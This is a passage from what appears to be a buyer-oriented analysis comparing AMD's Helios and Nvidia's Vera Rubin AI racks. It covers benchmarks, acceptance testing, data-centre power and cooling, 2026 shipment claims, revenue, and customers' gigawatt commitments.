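In the same round, Nvidia trained FLUX.1 on 512 GB300 GPUs in 17.1 minutes. Most of that difference probably comes from newer hardware, so it is weak evidence about the software. The difference in scale is more important. Nvidia used 8,192 GPUs to train the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model much closer to the frontier than anything AMD entered.

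Vera Rubin completed all seven benchmarks in the November MLPerf round. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of GB300s, according to NVIDIA (2026). A week later, AMD's MLPerf posts included no article about that round, so AMD probably did not enter Helios.

These benchmarks provide little evidence of endurance, even for Nvidia. At the failure rate assumed above, a cluster of 8,192 GPUs would run for about six hours between failures, so a benchmark run of a few minutes would rarely include one. The stronger evidence for Nvidia is that AI companies have trained frontier models on its GPUs for years.

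No frontier training run on Helios appears to have been reported by early December 2026. In its launch statement, AMD promised details of "frontier training and inference", but its examples were more modest. OpenAI was using Triton to tune "GPT-class workloads" for the MI455X, and Meta had begun testing and validating its workloads. Microsoft planned to use Helios for inference, according to NAND Research. OpenAI expected its first racks only in the fourth quarter, which also left little time for a long run.

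Meta's experience may not help other buyers much. Shan and colleagues report that most of Meta's orders are for a custom GPU with half the compute dies and memory stacks, which it intends to use for recommendation systems. They add that the Meta group building frontier models has no interest in this GPU.

A buyer who needs capacity in early 2027 should therefore order Helios for inference and treat training as a possible later use. A buyer who must train a frontier model on a fixed schedule would be safer with Nvidia until another customer has completed a long training run on Helios.

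### An acceptance test for the first rack

A buyer can test much of this before paying in full. The test below takes 40 days. At the $241 an hour estimated earlier for a Helios rack, it would cost about $230,000, or about 4% of the purchase price. The thresholds are starting points for negotiation.

| Days | Workload | Measurements | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | All-reduce and all-to-all on 72 GPUs, then again with one switch turned off | Bandwidth of every GPU | Any GPU is 5% slower than the median, the job stops when the switch goes off, or bandwidth falls by more than 10% |
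| 4–10 | The buyer's own model and one public model, with experts spread across the rack | Total output, speed per user, and accuracy at each load | Output is 10% below the agreed curve, or accuracy is 2 points below a trusted system's at any load |
| 11–40 | Training a mixture-of-experts model on all 72 GPUs | Prediction error, unplanned stops, time to resume | Error drifts outside the range of the reference runs, four or more unplanned stops, or any restart takes over ten minutes |

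The rack should run public software releases throughout, because those are the versions the buyer will have to maintain. AMD's published material can help set the targets. *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) gives instructions for repeating the June results, and AMD publishes training speeds per GPU for the MI355X. A buyer should ask for the equivalent instructions and speeds for Helios and write the speeds into the contract.

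In the serving stage, the buyer should test every load it expects to use, because of faults like the one at 64 requests. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so chance typically moves a score near 94% by about 0.7 points. A drop of 2 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the buyer should repeat the run before refusing the rack.

For the training stage, the buyer first trains the same model two or three times on a system it trusts, with the same data in the same order, to see how much the results normally vary. Results on Helios won't match exactly, because the chips differ, but they should stay within that variation. The buyer should also stop a GPU's process and shut down a compute tray without warning, to check whether the job resumes correctly from its last checkpoint. These planned stops count towards the restart time but not towards the four unplanned stops.

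At the failure rate assumed above, a rack would have about one unplanned stop in 30 days. It would have four or more only about 2% of the time, so the test would rarely reject a good rack. But a rack with four times that failure rate would still pass about 40% of the time, because one rack doesn't run for enough GPU-hours in a month to measure its reliability well.

A customer planning to train on many racks should therefore add a second test when the first 14 racks arrive. One week on their 1,008 GPUs provides more than three times as many GPU-hours as a month on one rack, and it also tests the network between racks. Nvidia reports that Vera Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 nearly 3.9 times as fast on 1,024 GPUs as on 256, a scaling efficiency of more than 97%. Before accepting the rest of the order, the customer could ask AMD to come within a few percentage points of that efficiency.

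## Preparing a data centre to take Helios racks

A Helios rack can't begin its acceptance tests until the building can power and cool it. The rack weighs about 3.2 tonnes, draws up to 246 kW of electricity, which it turns into heat, and is twice as wide as a Vera Rubin NVL72. For most operators the width will matter less than the power and cooling, unless they have already packed the hall tightly for Nvidia's racks.

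### The Open Rack Wide standard

Helios follows Open Rack Wide, a specification that Meta introduced in October 2025 for racks twice as wide as the Open Compute Project's earlier ones. AMD says the earlier racks were meant mainly for general-purpose servers. The new standard provides for more power, liquid cooling and trays wide enough for large accelerators. AMD (2025) says the extra width also spreads out the weight and makes servicing easier. The Open Compute Project's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* (2026) lists the specification among the project's newly approved contributions as of April.

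Two racks can follow the standard and still need different power equipment. At the 2025 summit, AMD's rack had its own power shelves, the units that convert the building's supply to low-voltage direct current. Meta's version took its power from a sidecar, a separate cabinet next to the rack, as TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree* describes. Equipment makers can also change AMD's design, so an operator should get drawings of its exact rack from the company that will build it.

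| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,200 mm | 600 mm |
| Height | 44 OpenU, or about 2,110 mm before counting the frame | 2,300 mm overall |
| Weight | nearly 7,000 lb (3.2 tonnes) | about 4,000 lb (1.8 tonnes) |
| Power | up to 246 kW | estimates of 190 or 230 kW, depending on the setting |
| Busbar | 50 V | 54 V, rated for 5,000 amps |
| Coolant flow | 385 litres a minute | ask the rack's maker |
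| Coolant temperature at the inlet | ask the rack's maker | 45°C |

The Helios dimensions and coolant flow come from ServeTheHome. Lyall's *AMD at CES* reported the weight months before production, so the final figure may differ. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker, used the power figure when it designed a data centre for Helios with AMD. For Vera Rubin, the weight and coolant temperature come from NVIDIA. The dimensions and busbar rating come from GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, which describes GIGABYTE's version of the rack.

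Vera Rubin's power use is less certain. Spheron, a GPU cloud company, says Nvidia doesn't publish a figure and traces both estimates to one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. The estimates fit the GPU's two power settings, which differ by 500 watts per GPU, or 36 kW across the rack. Rack builders plan for similar amounts. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack, and GIGABYTE allows for up to 240 kW. An operator who wants to run Vera Rubin at full power should plan for 240 kW per rack, almost the same as for Helios.

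### Doors, lifts and floors

A Vera Rubin rack is narrow enough to fit through an ordinary door, but it is taller than many doors. Helios is probably about as tall with its frame included, and it needs an opening more than 1.2 m wide unless the rack is less than 1.2 m deep. Nvidia says it keeps its racks narrow partly to make them easier to ship.

Lifts may be a harder limit, because they have to carry the rack, its packaging and the machine that moves it. The compute trays could be shipped separately to reduce the load. Each weighs 170 lb, according to ServeTheHome, so removing all 18 takes about 1.4 tonnes off the rack and leaves it about as heavy as a complete Vera Rubin rack. But installers then have to fit every tray on site, which undoes some of the checking done at the factory.

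Helios is heavier than Vera Rubin, but if both racks are 1.2 m deep, it puts less weight on each square metre of floor, an average of about 2.2 tonnes compared with about 2.5. Each rack's weight rests on a few feet or wheels, so a structural engineer should check the load on each floor tile, both where the rack will stand and along the route to it.

Many existing halls will need strengthening for either system. An older guide from the Open Compute Project, written for buildings that rent space to several companies, describes racks that weigh 500 kg and draw 6.6 kW. The heaviest racks it mentions weigh 1,400 kg and draw 36 kW.

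### Power feed and conversion

The 72 GPUs in a Helios rack can draw 180 kW of the rack's 246 kW, at AMD's maximum of 2,500 watts each. The rest goes to the CPUs, switches, network cards and other parts.

Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 245 kW rack on a 50-volt busbar draws 4,900 amps. Carrying that much current across a hall would waste a lot of energy and need very thick conductors. The building therefore supplies alternating current at a higher voltage, and the power shelves convert it in or beside the rack. On a 415-volt three-phase supply, the same rack draws about 340 amps.

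The operator also has to plan for a partial power failure. GIGABYTE's Vera Rubin rack has four power shelves of 110 kW, which together supply far more than it needs. If two separate feeds each supply two shelves, losing one feed leaves 220 kW, slightly too little for a rack at full power. A buyer of either system should ask whether the rack slows down or switches off in that case.

Power use can also change suddenly, especially in training, because the GPUs work in step. Nvidia has put capacitors in its rack that store 400 joules per GPU and says they cut peak current by up to 25%. They hold 29 kilojoules in total, enough to run the rack at 230 kW for an eighth of a second. That can smooth out brief swings, but the hall still needs batteries for a power cut. Anyone planning to train on Helios should ask AMD how quickly the rack's power use can change, and pass the answer to the companies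 supplying the backup power and the grid connection.

### Coolant supply and temperature

Two loops of liquid usually cool these racks. One runs through the rack, and the other carries heat out of the building. In a coolant distribution unit, heat passes from the first loop to the second without the liquids mixing. Keeping the liquids apart protects the narrow channels next to the chips from dirt in the building's water, but that water still has to be clean. GIGABYTE requires it to meet a published industry standard.

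The flow rate determines how much the coolant warms up in the rack:

temperature rise = heat per second ÷ (mass of coolant per second × heat capacity)

At 245 kW and a flow of 385 litres a minute, the coolant in a Helios rack warms by about 9°C if it is mostly water. If the pumps supplied only half that flow, it would warm by about 18°C, and the GPUs would probably have to slow down.

Vera Rubin can take coolant at 45°C, so operators in many climates can use dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators with fans, instead of refrigeration. Nvidia says that running at 45°C instead of 35°C saves enough power for up to 10% more racks. Schneider's design for Helios uses chilled water, which usually takes more electricity than dry cooling. The chilled water may be there to cool the air in the room, so it doesn't prove that Helios needs colder coolant. Dry coolers can't cool anything below the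 outdoor temperature, so an operator should get AMD's temperature limit in writing before building a hall without chillers.

How much heat Helios releases into the air is also unclear. Vera Rubin is entirely liquid-cooled, and ServeTheHome says virtually every part of Helios is too. But Schneider says in a press release that liquid cooling in its design removes up to 84% of the heat (Mining Weekly, *Schneider Electric and AMD Release First Helios Platform Reference Design*, 2026). The 84% most likely covers the whole cluster, including network and storage equipment with fans. If it applied to the Helios racks alone, each would put 39 kW into the room, about as much as three ordinary enterprise racks. For existing buildings, the design offers heat exchangers in the racks' rear doors, which cool the air as it leaves. This is a first for a Schneider reference design, according to Fierce Network's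 *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026).

### Cabling and servicing

The four cartridges at the back of a Helios rack carry the scale-up network, so installers only have to connect the rack to the rest of the cluster. Each rack has 144 ports of 800 gigabits for the scale-out network if it has two Vulcano cards per GPU, the same number as Vera Rubin, and 216 if it has three. Across 32 racks, the third card adds about 2,300 cables, plus the switch ports and overhead trays they need, so the operator should settle the number of cards before ordering fibre. Wide racks also make each row longer, which may put some racks out of reach of short copper cables.

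Technicians can replace a tray without reconnecting cables or hoses by hand, because its power, coolant and network connectors engage as it slides in. Pushing in a Helios compute tray takes about 265 lb of force, so staff need a lifting machine and an aisle wide enough to use it.

It isn't clear that the double width makes Helios easier to service than Vera Rubin. Nvidia also fits four GPUs in each compute tray, at half the width, and has removed the cables and hoses inside. It says this cut the time to assemble a tray from nearly two hours to five minutes. AMD uses the extra room for larger GPUs, a possible third network card for each one, and the cables and retimers that Nvidia's design avoids. A buyer could settle the question by asking each company to replace a tray during a site visit.

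### How many racks fit in a 10-megawatt hall

Suppose a hall has a 10 MW grid connection. Some of this power runs the cooling, and some is lost in electrical equipment. Operators measure these overheads by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Schneider says its design can reach a PUE as low as about 1.12 at full load. This example uses that figure for both systems and assumes that storage, network switches and other servers take 10% of the power that reaches the computing equipment.

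number of racks = grid power ÷ PUE × 0.9 ÷ power per rack

At a PUE of 1.12, 8.9 MW reaches the computers and 8.0 MW is left for the AI racks. The table rounds down to whole racks.

| | Helios at 246 kW | Vera Rubin at 230 kW (estimate) | Vera Rubin at 190 kW (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 32 | 34 | 42 |
| GPUs | 2,304 | 2,448 | 3,024 |
| Total HBM | 995 TB | 705 TB | 871 TB |
| Length of the racks side by side | 38 m | 20 m | 25 m |
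| Racks if the PUE is 1.5 | 24 | 26 | 31 |

Supermicro plans slightly more cautiously, allowing 5 MW for every 1,152 Vera Rubin GPUs, which would put 32 racks in this hall. An operator should also check whether a landlord's "10 MW" is the grid connection or the power available to the computers. If it is the power available to the computers, the hall could hold 36 Helios racks.

When power is the limit, AMD's 15% lead in dense FP4 compute shrinks to 8%, because two more Vera Rubin racks fit in this hall. At Vera Rubin's lower power setting, it would move ahead if each GPU kept more than 88% of its peak speed. Operators may be able to limit the power of Helios as well, so it would help to ask AMD for the rack's measured output at several settings. AMD leads in total memory at both Vera Rubin settings, by 41% at full power and 14% at the lower one.

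The double width of the Helios racks adds little floor space compared with what transformers, generators and cooling equipment need for 10 MW. If each row needs 3 m from front to back, including its share of the aisles, the Helios racks take up 115 square metres and the full-power Vera Rubin racks 61. Poor cooling would matter much more than the extra width, since a PUE of 1.5, which Fierce Network gives as roughly the industry average, would reduce the number of Helios racks the site could power by eight.

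### Using a hall built for the other system

A hall built for Helios should be able to take Vera Rubin with modest changes, because it already has enough power at each position, a strong enough floor and plenty of width. The operator would have to change the coolant connections and probably the power connections, and check the coolant flow that each rack needs. Two Vera Rubin racks would fit in the space of one Helios rack, but the hall could power only about half of the racks that would fit.

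Fitting Helios racks into a hall designed for Vera Rubin is harder than the reverse. If an operator had laid out the example hall for exactly 34 Vera Rubin racks, only 17 Helios racks would fit in the same rows. They would use 4.2 MW, a little over half the power set aside for AI racks. The coolant might also be too warm, the doors too narrow and the air cooling too weak.

An operator who wants to postpone the choice should build to the more demanding requirement in each case:

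- rack positions 1.2 m wide, with about 250 kW available at each
- doors, lifts and floors that can take a 3.2-tonne rack
- pipes sized for at least 385 litres of coolant a minute per rack, with valves at each position
- space and pipework for chillers, even if the first racks don't need them
- alternating current supplied to every position, with the power shelves bought as part of the rack

Vera Rubin racks would leave half of each position free for network equipment or a coolant distribution unit. The operator can leave the chillers and the final connections until it has chosen a supplier. The Stack (2025) reports that the Open Compute Project calls these "late-binding decisions" and wants common building standards to make them easier. Nvidia has also contributed a rack design to the project, so engineers can start from published designs for both companies' racks.

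### What can go wrong during installation

If the racks arrive before the grid connection is ready, the buyer must still make repayments on them, which would be about $4 million a month for 32 Helios racks on the earlier estimate. Signs that the connection may be late include a utility that won't commit to a date and repeated delays in transformer deliveries. The buyer can reduce the risk by tying delivery of the racks to a successful test of the hall with load banks, which are large heaters that draw as much power as the racks will.

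Mistakes in the power equipment are easiest to catch in the purchase order and drawings. A purchase order that lists only "Open Rack Wide" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether the power shelves are in the rack or in a sidecar. Shelves made for Nvidia's 54-volt busbar may not suit AMD's 50-volt one. Schneider has so far validated its Helios design only against American electrical standards, so a European operator who copied it could end up with the wrong voltages or parts that local rules don't allow. The rack's maker and the electrical contractor should both sign one drawing that gives the voltage, connectors and number of feeds.

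Coolant leaks may start too small to see, so the operator should watch for falling pressure, a reservoir that needs frequent topping up, and alarms from moisture sensors under the racks. Pressurising the pipes with gas before filling them finds many leaks before coolant can damage anything. Installers should also flush the pipes, because dirt left from construction can block the cooling channels. A blockage reduces the flow and makes some GPUs run hotter than their neighbours, even though no coolant is escaping.

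A pump failure leaves very little time to react. Assuming the rack and its pipes hold 100 litres of coolant, the coolant would warm by about 6°C every ten seconds at full power. The pumps therefore need backup power as much as the computers do.

Some racks will pass their factory tests but fail on site, because transport can loosen parts and a tray may not be fully inserted. The signs are missing GPUs, repeated errors on one link, or a tray that runs hotter than the rest. Technicians can narrow down the cause by swapping the suspect tray with a working one. If the fault moves with the tray, they need a new tray. If it stays in the same slot, the problem is probably in the cable cartridge, busbar or coolant connection at the back of the rack, which will take longer to repair. Buyers should keep spare trays and coolant connectors on site, and ask for each rack's factory test results to tell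 whether a fault was there before shipping.

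## What "full production" meant, and what shipped

AMD's public statements left it unclear when customers would receive their Helios racks. At the launch on 23 July 2026, Lisa Su said that "Helios is in full production" and that shipments would start at the end of the third quarter, The Straits Times reported. She probably meant that factories were making the chips in quantity and that work on the racks had begun. By early November, five customers had their first racks running, but AMD has not disclosed how many racks that was. Nvidia's Vera Rubin brought in about $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October.

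### From the first samples to a working rack

The table gives the usual order of events for a product like Helios, with the phrases companies tend to use at each stage. No industry standard defines these phrases, so the last column describes common usage.

| Stage | What happens | Usual phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | The chip company sends a few early chips to selected customers | "sampling", "engineering samples" |
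| Qualification | The company and its customers check that chips, trays and a complete rack meet their requirements | "on track", "validated" |
| Volume chip production | TSMC makes the chips in large numbers, and packaging plants join them to their HBM | "in production", "full production" |
| Rack assembly and testing | A manufacturer fits the trays, switches and cables together and tests the whole rack | "full production", "ramping" |
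| Shipment | The chips or the finished rack leave for the buyer | "shipping", "revenue shipment" |
| Installation | Technicians connect power, coolant and network, and switch the rack on | "online" |
| Acceptance | The buyer runs its own tests and accepts or refuses the rack | companies rarely announce this |
| Customer workloads | The rack trains models or answers users' requests | "running workloads", "production tokens" |

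"In production" is the weakest of these claims, because it can be true when a factory has made very few units for sale. "Full production" suggests that factories have reached their planned rate, but chip companies also use it when volume manufacturing has only just started. For a rack-scale system, the phrase could refer to either the chips or the finished racks.

A revenue shipment is one the seller can book as a sale, normally because the buyer now controls the goods. The buyer of a GPU is often a server maker, so AMD can book the revenue before the rack is finished. The rack is "online" later, once it has power, cooling and a network connection and is running software, though that software may still be a test.

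AMD's Venice CPU shows how long the later stages take. AMD began revenue shipments of Venice in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Server makers planned to have their first Venice systems available in the fourth quarter, and cloud companies planned to start renting out Venice machines in early 2027. A business that rents its servers may therefore wait a quarter or two after AMD has booked the revenue. The wait could be longer for a liquid-cooled rack, which is far harder to install than a CPU.

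AMD tries to save time by running some stages in parallel. Doug Huang, who leads the company's data-centre platform engineering, described the method in The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track* (2026), saying that "the factories nowadays are really extensions to the labs." Long before the chips exist, engineers put hot plates in their place to check the rack's cooling. They test every component, test it again as it goes into a rack, and then test the whole rack. They also rehearse the shipping to make sure that a rack can survive the journey.

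This probably saves months, but a hot plate can't reveal a bad network link or a software fault. Some problems will appear only in complete racks, and by then the factories may already be making chips in volume.

### What Su's statement covered

In July, AMD scheduled the first Helios shipments for the end of the third quarter and a broader ramp for the fourth, according to Converge Digest's *AMD Puts Helios Into Production as AI Reshapes Data Centers*. A ramp is the climb from the first few units to the planned rate of output. At the launch, Sachin Katti of OpenAI said his company would deploy Helios "at massive scale starting towards the end of this year", The Straits Times reported.

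This schedule rules out the most literal reading of "full production", that the factories had already reached their full rate in July, because that would have left little to ramp. Twelve days after Su's speech, AMD wrote in its second-quarter results that "Helios begins to ramp", and output was still rising in November.

The more modest reading fits the evidence well. In May, AMD had begun sampling its MI450 series, which includes the MI455X, and was approaching production, according to Wccftech's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs*. A silicon wafer typically spends three months or more in a leading-edge factory before packaging starts, so the GPUs AMD shipped before its third quarter closed on 26 September had probably entered production by June. Chip production was therefore well under way when Su spoke, even if few racks were being built.

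AMD was less careful about the word "deployed". In its August results, AMD wrote that Helios "is being deployed by" at least nine named companies, although shipments were still about seven weeks away. One of them, Anthropic, planned to begin its main deployment in 2027. AMD must have been counting orders and preparations as well as racks.

Buyers should ask when a rack will have passed its acceptance test, because they may not be able to rely on it until months after it ships. Suppose a rack leaves the factory on 15 December 2026, transport takes a week and installation takes two. Testing can begin on 5 January, and the 40-day acceptance test described earlier would end on 14 February. AMD could correctly count this rack as a 2026 shipment, but the customer couldn't rely on it until the middle of the next quarter.

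### The dispute in February over a delay

Five months before the launch, AMD and the research firm SemiAnalysis publicly disagreed about whether Helios would be late. In an update on its InferenceX benchmark, SemiAnalysis predicted that AMD would produce only engineering samples and small numbers of Helios racks in the second half of 2026. It expected mass production to ramp up and the first "production tokens" (tokens generated in real service) to appear only by the second quarter of 2027.

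SemiAnalysis blamed "manufacturing delays" but gave no details. Its founder, Dylan Patel, pointed to difficulties with TSMC's 2-nanometre process, according to Wccftech's *The Race for the Best AI Infrastructure Heats Up*. The Next Platform had also heard rumours that the rack had a heat problem.

A delay in a company's first rack-scale system would not have been surprising. Nvidia designed racks for its Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, but The Next Platform notes that they never came to market, apart from one machine that Amazon's cloud business bought.

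AMD denied the report at once. Anush Elangovan, who runs its software development, wrote that the MI455X was "right on target for shipments in 2H 2026" (Killian, *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch Is Total BS*). He told SemiAnalysis, "your assessment is still wrong", according to Tom's Hardware.

Forrest Norrod, the head of AMD's data-centre business, promised more than Elangovan had. On a call with investors, he said AMD had no significant thermal problem and had dealt with that risk long before. He was "highly confident" that Helios would reach "high volume" before the end of 2026. The Next Platform gave another reason to believe AMD. The company had mentioned no delay in its results on 3 February, and hiding a known delay of that size could have got it into trouble with US securities regulators.

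The two sides were partly talking about different stages. SemiAnalysis had predicted some production in the second half of 2026, so Elangovan's "shipments" could happen without proving it wrong. Killian pointed out at the time that "shipments" in the chip industry can mean anything from early chips for qualification to deployment in volume.

Elangovan was right, since AMD shipped the MI455X in volume in the third quarter. SemiAnalysis was probably wrong about when Helios would generate its first production tokens. Five customers were running their own models on Helios by 3 November, about five months before the quarter SemiAnalysis had named, but AMD didn't say whether those models were serving the public.

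The rest of the dispute is harder to settle because neither side put a number on "high volume" or "low volume". If AMD ships a few dozen racks by the end of December, SemiAnalysis' description of the second half of 2026 will have been fair, while several hundred would support Norrod.

SemiAnalysis' explanation for the delay has held up less well. By July, Shan and colleagues, writing for the same firm, were calling the MI455X the most advanced chip to come out of any factory. They now traced the trouble to the rack. They reported that its cables and retimers slowed assembly, and that the backplane, the wiring that joins the trays, had reliability problems. If they are right, the bottleneck was building racks rather than making chips.

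In November, Su spoke of GPUs shipping "in volume" but only of customers' "first" racks, which fits this account. But any new product might be at that stage a few weeks after its first shipments, so her wording doesn't prove that assembly was running late. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that every 72 GPUs AMD ships will soon become a working rack.

### What AMD had shipped by early December

AMD gave its fullest account on 3 November, with its third-quarter results. "We started shipping MI455X in volume in the quarter," Su told analysts, according to Kovar. She said Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online and were running their latest models on them. HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others were about to start shipping their own racks, which she expected to greatly increase deployments before the end of the year.

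By this account, AMD kept to its July schedule, at least for the GPUs. The date for the racks is less clear, because Su didn't say that any were online before the quarter ended. AMD had planned to start shipping only around then, so some may have started up in October. AMD had said that OpenAI expected to bring Helios online from the fourth quarter, and OpenAI met that date or was slightly early.

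The first racks probably didn't come from the four large server makers, since they had yet to start shipping. AMD delivers its early racks through a manufacturing partner that specialises in introducing new products. The Next Platform was "reasonably certain" that this partner was Sanmina. AMD had bought ZT Systems for $4.9 billion, kept its engineers and sold its factories to Sanmina for $3 billion. Customers of HPE or Dell therefore depend on how quickly those companies learn to build a rack that Sanmina's staff may have been working on for months.

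Meta, one of the five customers, was testing early systems, according to a Reuters report cited in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026). This doesn't contradict AMD's account, because a rack under test is also online and can run Meta's latest models. But it suggests that Meta was still at or before the acceptance stage, whereas a listener could easily have taken Su to mean that Helios was already in everyday use there. The other four customers may have been further along.

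Meta's racks may not be standard Helios either, since most of its orders are for the custom version described earlier. Shan and colleagues add that this version has six half-capacity switches instead of twelve full-capacity ones. AMD did not say which version Meta had running.

The most important missing figure is the number of racks. Su's statement would be true even if each of the five customers had only one. AMD also hasn't disclosed how many MI455X GPUs it shipped, how much revenue they brought in, whether any customer has completed acceptance, or how often the racks fail.

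AMD's revenue allows a very rough estimate of how many Helios racks it sold. Revenue in its data-centre segment rose by about $1.8 billion, from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $8.5 billion in the third. If the whole increase had come from complete Helios racks, at the earlier press estimate of $5.25 million each, AMD would have sold about 350. The true number was probably much lower, because sales of server CPUs were also growing quickly and some of the new GPUs had probably not yet been installed in racks. However, if sales of AMD's older GPUs fell, the new ones could have brought in more than $1.8 billion, which would raise the estimate.

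The same method gives a first estimate for the fourth quarter. AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion, up from $13.4 billion in the third quarter. If Helios accounted for the whole increase, AMD would ship about 690 racks. Venice CPUs will account for some of the increase, but weaker PC sales could hide some of the growth in Helios. A few hundred racks is a reasonable guess, and would make Norrod's "high volume" defensible. But if assembly is as slow as Shan and colleagues reported, more of the revenue will come from GPUs that customers can't yet use.

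Later news did little to narrow these estimates. The test results AMD presented in mid-November show that at least one Helios rack worked well enough to run a benchmark. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* still described HPE as "slated to ship" its racks, with a launch due in 2026. HPE then had about four weeks to launch on schedule. Anyone expecting a Helios rack from HPE before the end of the year could ask for its serial number and factory test results, which exist only after the rack is built.

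### Vera Rubin at the same stages

Nvidia claimed "full production" for Vera Rubin much earlier than AMD did for Helios. It announced this at CES in January 2026, with partners' products due in the second half of the year. By February factories were mass-producing the chips, according to the investment bank Evercore. But Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia still had to finalise the server and rack designs and qualify them with customers, and called the company's claims of readiness at CES "aggressive".

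Nvidia had ordered unusually fast HBM4, which then delayed Rubin's production. Nvidia and its suppliers had solved the problem by late July, according to Shan and colleagues, who also predicted then that Vera Rubin would produce tokens at scale before Helios.

NVIDIA said on 17 November, in its results for the quarter that ended on 25 October, that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped", but it did not say how many racks. The platform brought in about $20 billion in that quarter, its first, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

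| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| First claim of "full production" | July 2026 | January 2026 |
| Volume chip production | probably by June 2026 | by February 2026, according to Evercore |
| First known rack at a customer | by 3 November 2026 | July 2026, a pre-production rack at CoreWeave |
| First volume shipments | GPUs by 26 September, racks not disclosed | in the quarter ended 25 October |
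| Largest published run across several racks | none | 1,024 GPUs, or about 14 racks, in November |

AMD used "full production" more cautiously than Nvidia, judging by how soon shipments followed. AMD shipped GPUs in volume about two months after making the claim. Nvidia made the claim at CES in January, and the quarter in which it shipped began in late July, more than six months later. A customer who had planned a data centre around Nvidia's claim could have had an empty building for half a year.

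Nvidia was still well ahead in getting racks to work. The 1,024-GPU training run in the November MLPerf round needed racks that were installed, connected and stable enough to finish. No one has published a comparable result for Helios, so there is no public evidence that a customer has several Helios racks working together on one job.

### Comparing the revenue

AMD's data-centre segment, which includes CPUs and older GPUs as well as the MI455X, took in $8.5 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 September, a date given by ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка AMD в ЦОД-сегменте взлетела вдвое* (2026). Nvidia's $20 billion from Vera Rubin alone was 2.3 times that, and the revenue gap between Vera Rubin and Helios must be far larger, since Helios accounts for only part of AMD's total.

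At the estimated prices of $4.7 million to $6.7 million per rack given earlier, $20 billion would buy roughly 3,000 to 4,300 racks. The number would be lower if the $20 billion includes other Vera Rubin products. It would be higher if Nvidia sold mostly parts to rack makers, because Nvidia would then receive less than the full price of each rack. Even allowing for such errors, Nvidia probably shipped at least several times as many racks' worth of equipment as AMD.

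The dates favour Nvidia. Its quarter ended 29 days after AMD's, and those extra days came when shipments were probably at their highest. Suppose Vera Rubin's daily revenue rose in a straight line from zero over the 91 days of Nvidia's quarter. The revenue up to AMD's closing date would then be

$20 billion × (62 ÷ 91)² = $9.3 billion

More than half of the $20 billion would have come after AMD's reporting period ended. The remaining $9.3 billion is more than AMD's entire data-centre segment took in, so the different dates don't fully explain Nvidia's lead.

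But these figures are weak evidence of demand for Helios, because AMD had planned to begin shipping only at the end of the quarter and couldn't have earned much revenue from it by then, however many customers wanted it. Nvidia was also building its third generation of the same rack, with manufacturers who had already made the earlier ones. Its $20 billion is good evidence that it could supply racks in quantity in autumn 2026, which matters to a buyer with a deadline, but not that a Vera Rubin rack is better or cheaper than a Helios rack.

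Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter, so Vera Rubin made up only about 19%. Most of the rest presumably came from Blackwell systems and networking equipment. The Vera Rubin revenue therefore doesn't mean that any customer could get a rack quickly, and a company that ordered from Nvidia without a firm commitment to Vera Rubin could still have received the older generation.

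AMD's fourth-quarter results, due in early 2027, should allow a fairer comparison because they will cover the first full quarter of Helios shipments. The number of racks customers have accepted would be more useful than Helios revenue, though either would help. If AMD reports neither, a buyer can ask its own server maker, which will know how many Helios racks it has delivered and how many were returned or refused.

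## Converting gigawatt commitments into racks and delivery dates

AMD's largest customers have announced plans for up to 14 gigawatts (GW) of its GPUs, of which at least 1 GW is a binding order. A company further back in the queue has to work out how many racks these plans represent, how many AMD can build in 2027, and how many will be left for other customers.

### What each customer has agreed to

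OpenAI made the first commitment, which AMD (2025) listed with its November 2025 results as a partnership to deploy 6 GW of AMD GPUs, starting in the second half of 2026. AMD also listed an initial 50,000 GPUs for Oracle's cloud business from the third quarter of 2026. Meta followed in February 2026 with a deal that AMD (2026) described to analysts as 6 GW over five years, with a custom version of the MI450 series for the first gigawatt. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic agreed in July to take up to 2 GW from the first half of 2027. Microsoft is harder to plan around because AMD named it as a Helios customer at the launch without giving a size or a date.

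| Customer | Size | Start | Known terms | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | up to 6 GW | second half of 2026 | warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | first racks online, faster deployment planned through 2027 |
| Meta | up to 6 GW | second half of 2026 | first gigawatt binding, warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | first racks online, early systems under test |
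| Anthropic | up to 2 GW | first half of 2027 | AMD to invest up to $5 billion | first racks online, main deployment still to come |
| Oracle | 50,000 GPUs at first | third quarter of 2026 | none announced | first racks online, number undisclosed |
| Microsoft | not announced | not announced | none announced | first racks online, number undisclosed |

In its report for the quarter to June 2026, AMD (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Meta each "intends to deploy up to 6 gigawatts". But AMD's regulatory filing, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha (2026), limits Meta's binding commitment to the first gigawatt. When an analyst on the February call asked Lisa Su whether Meta could opt out, she answered that "the first gigawatt is committed".

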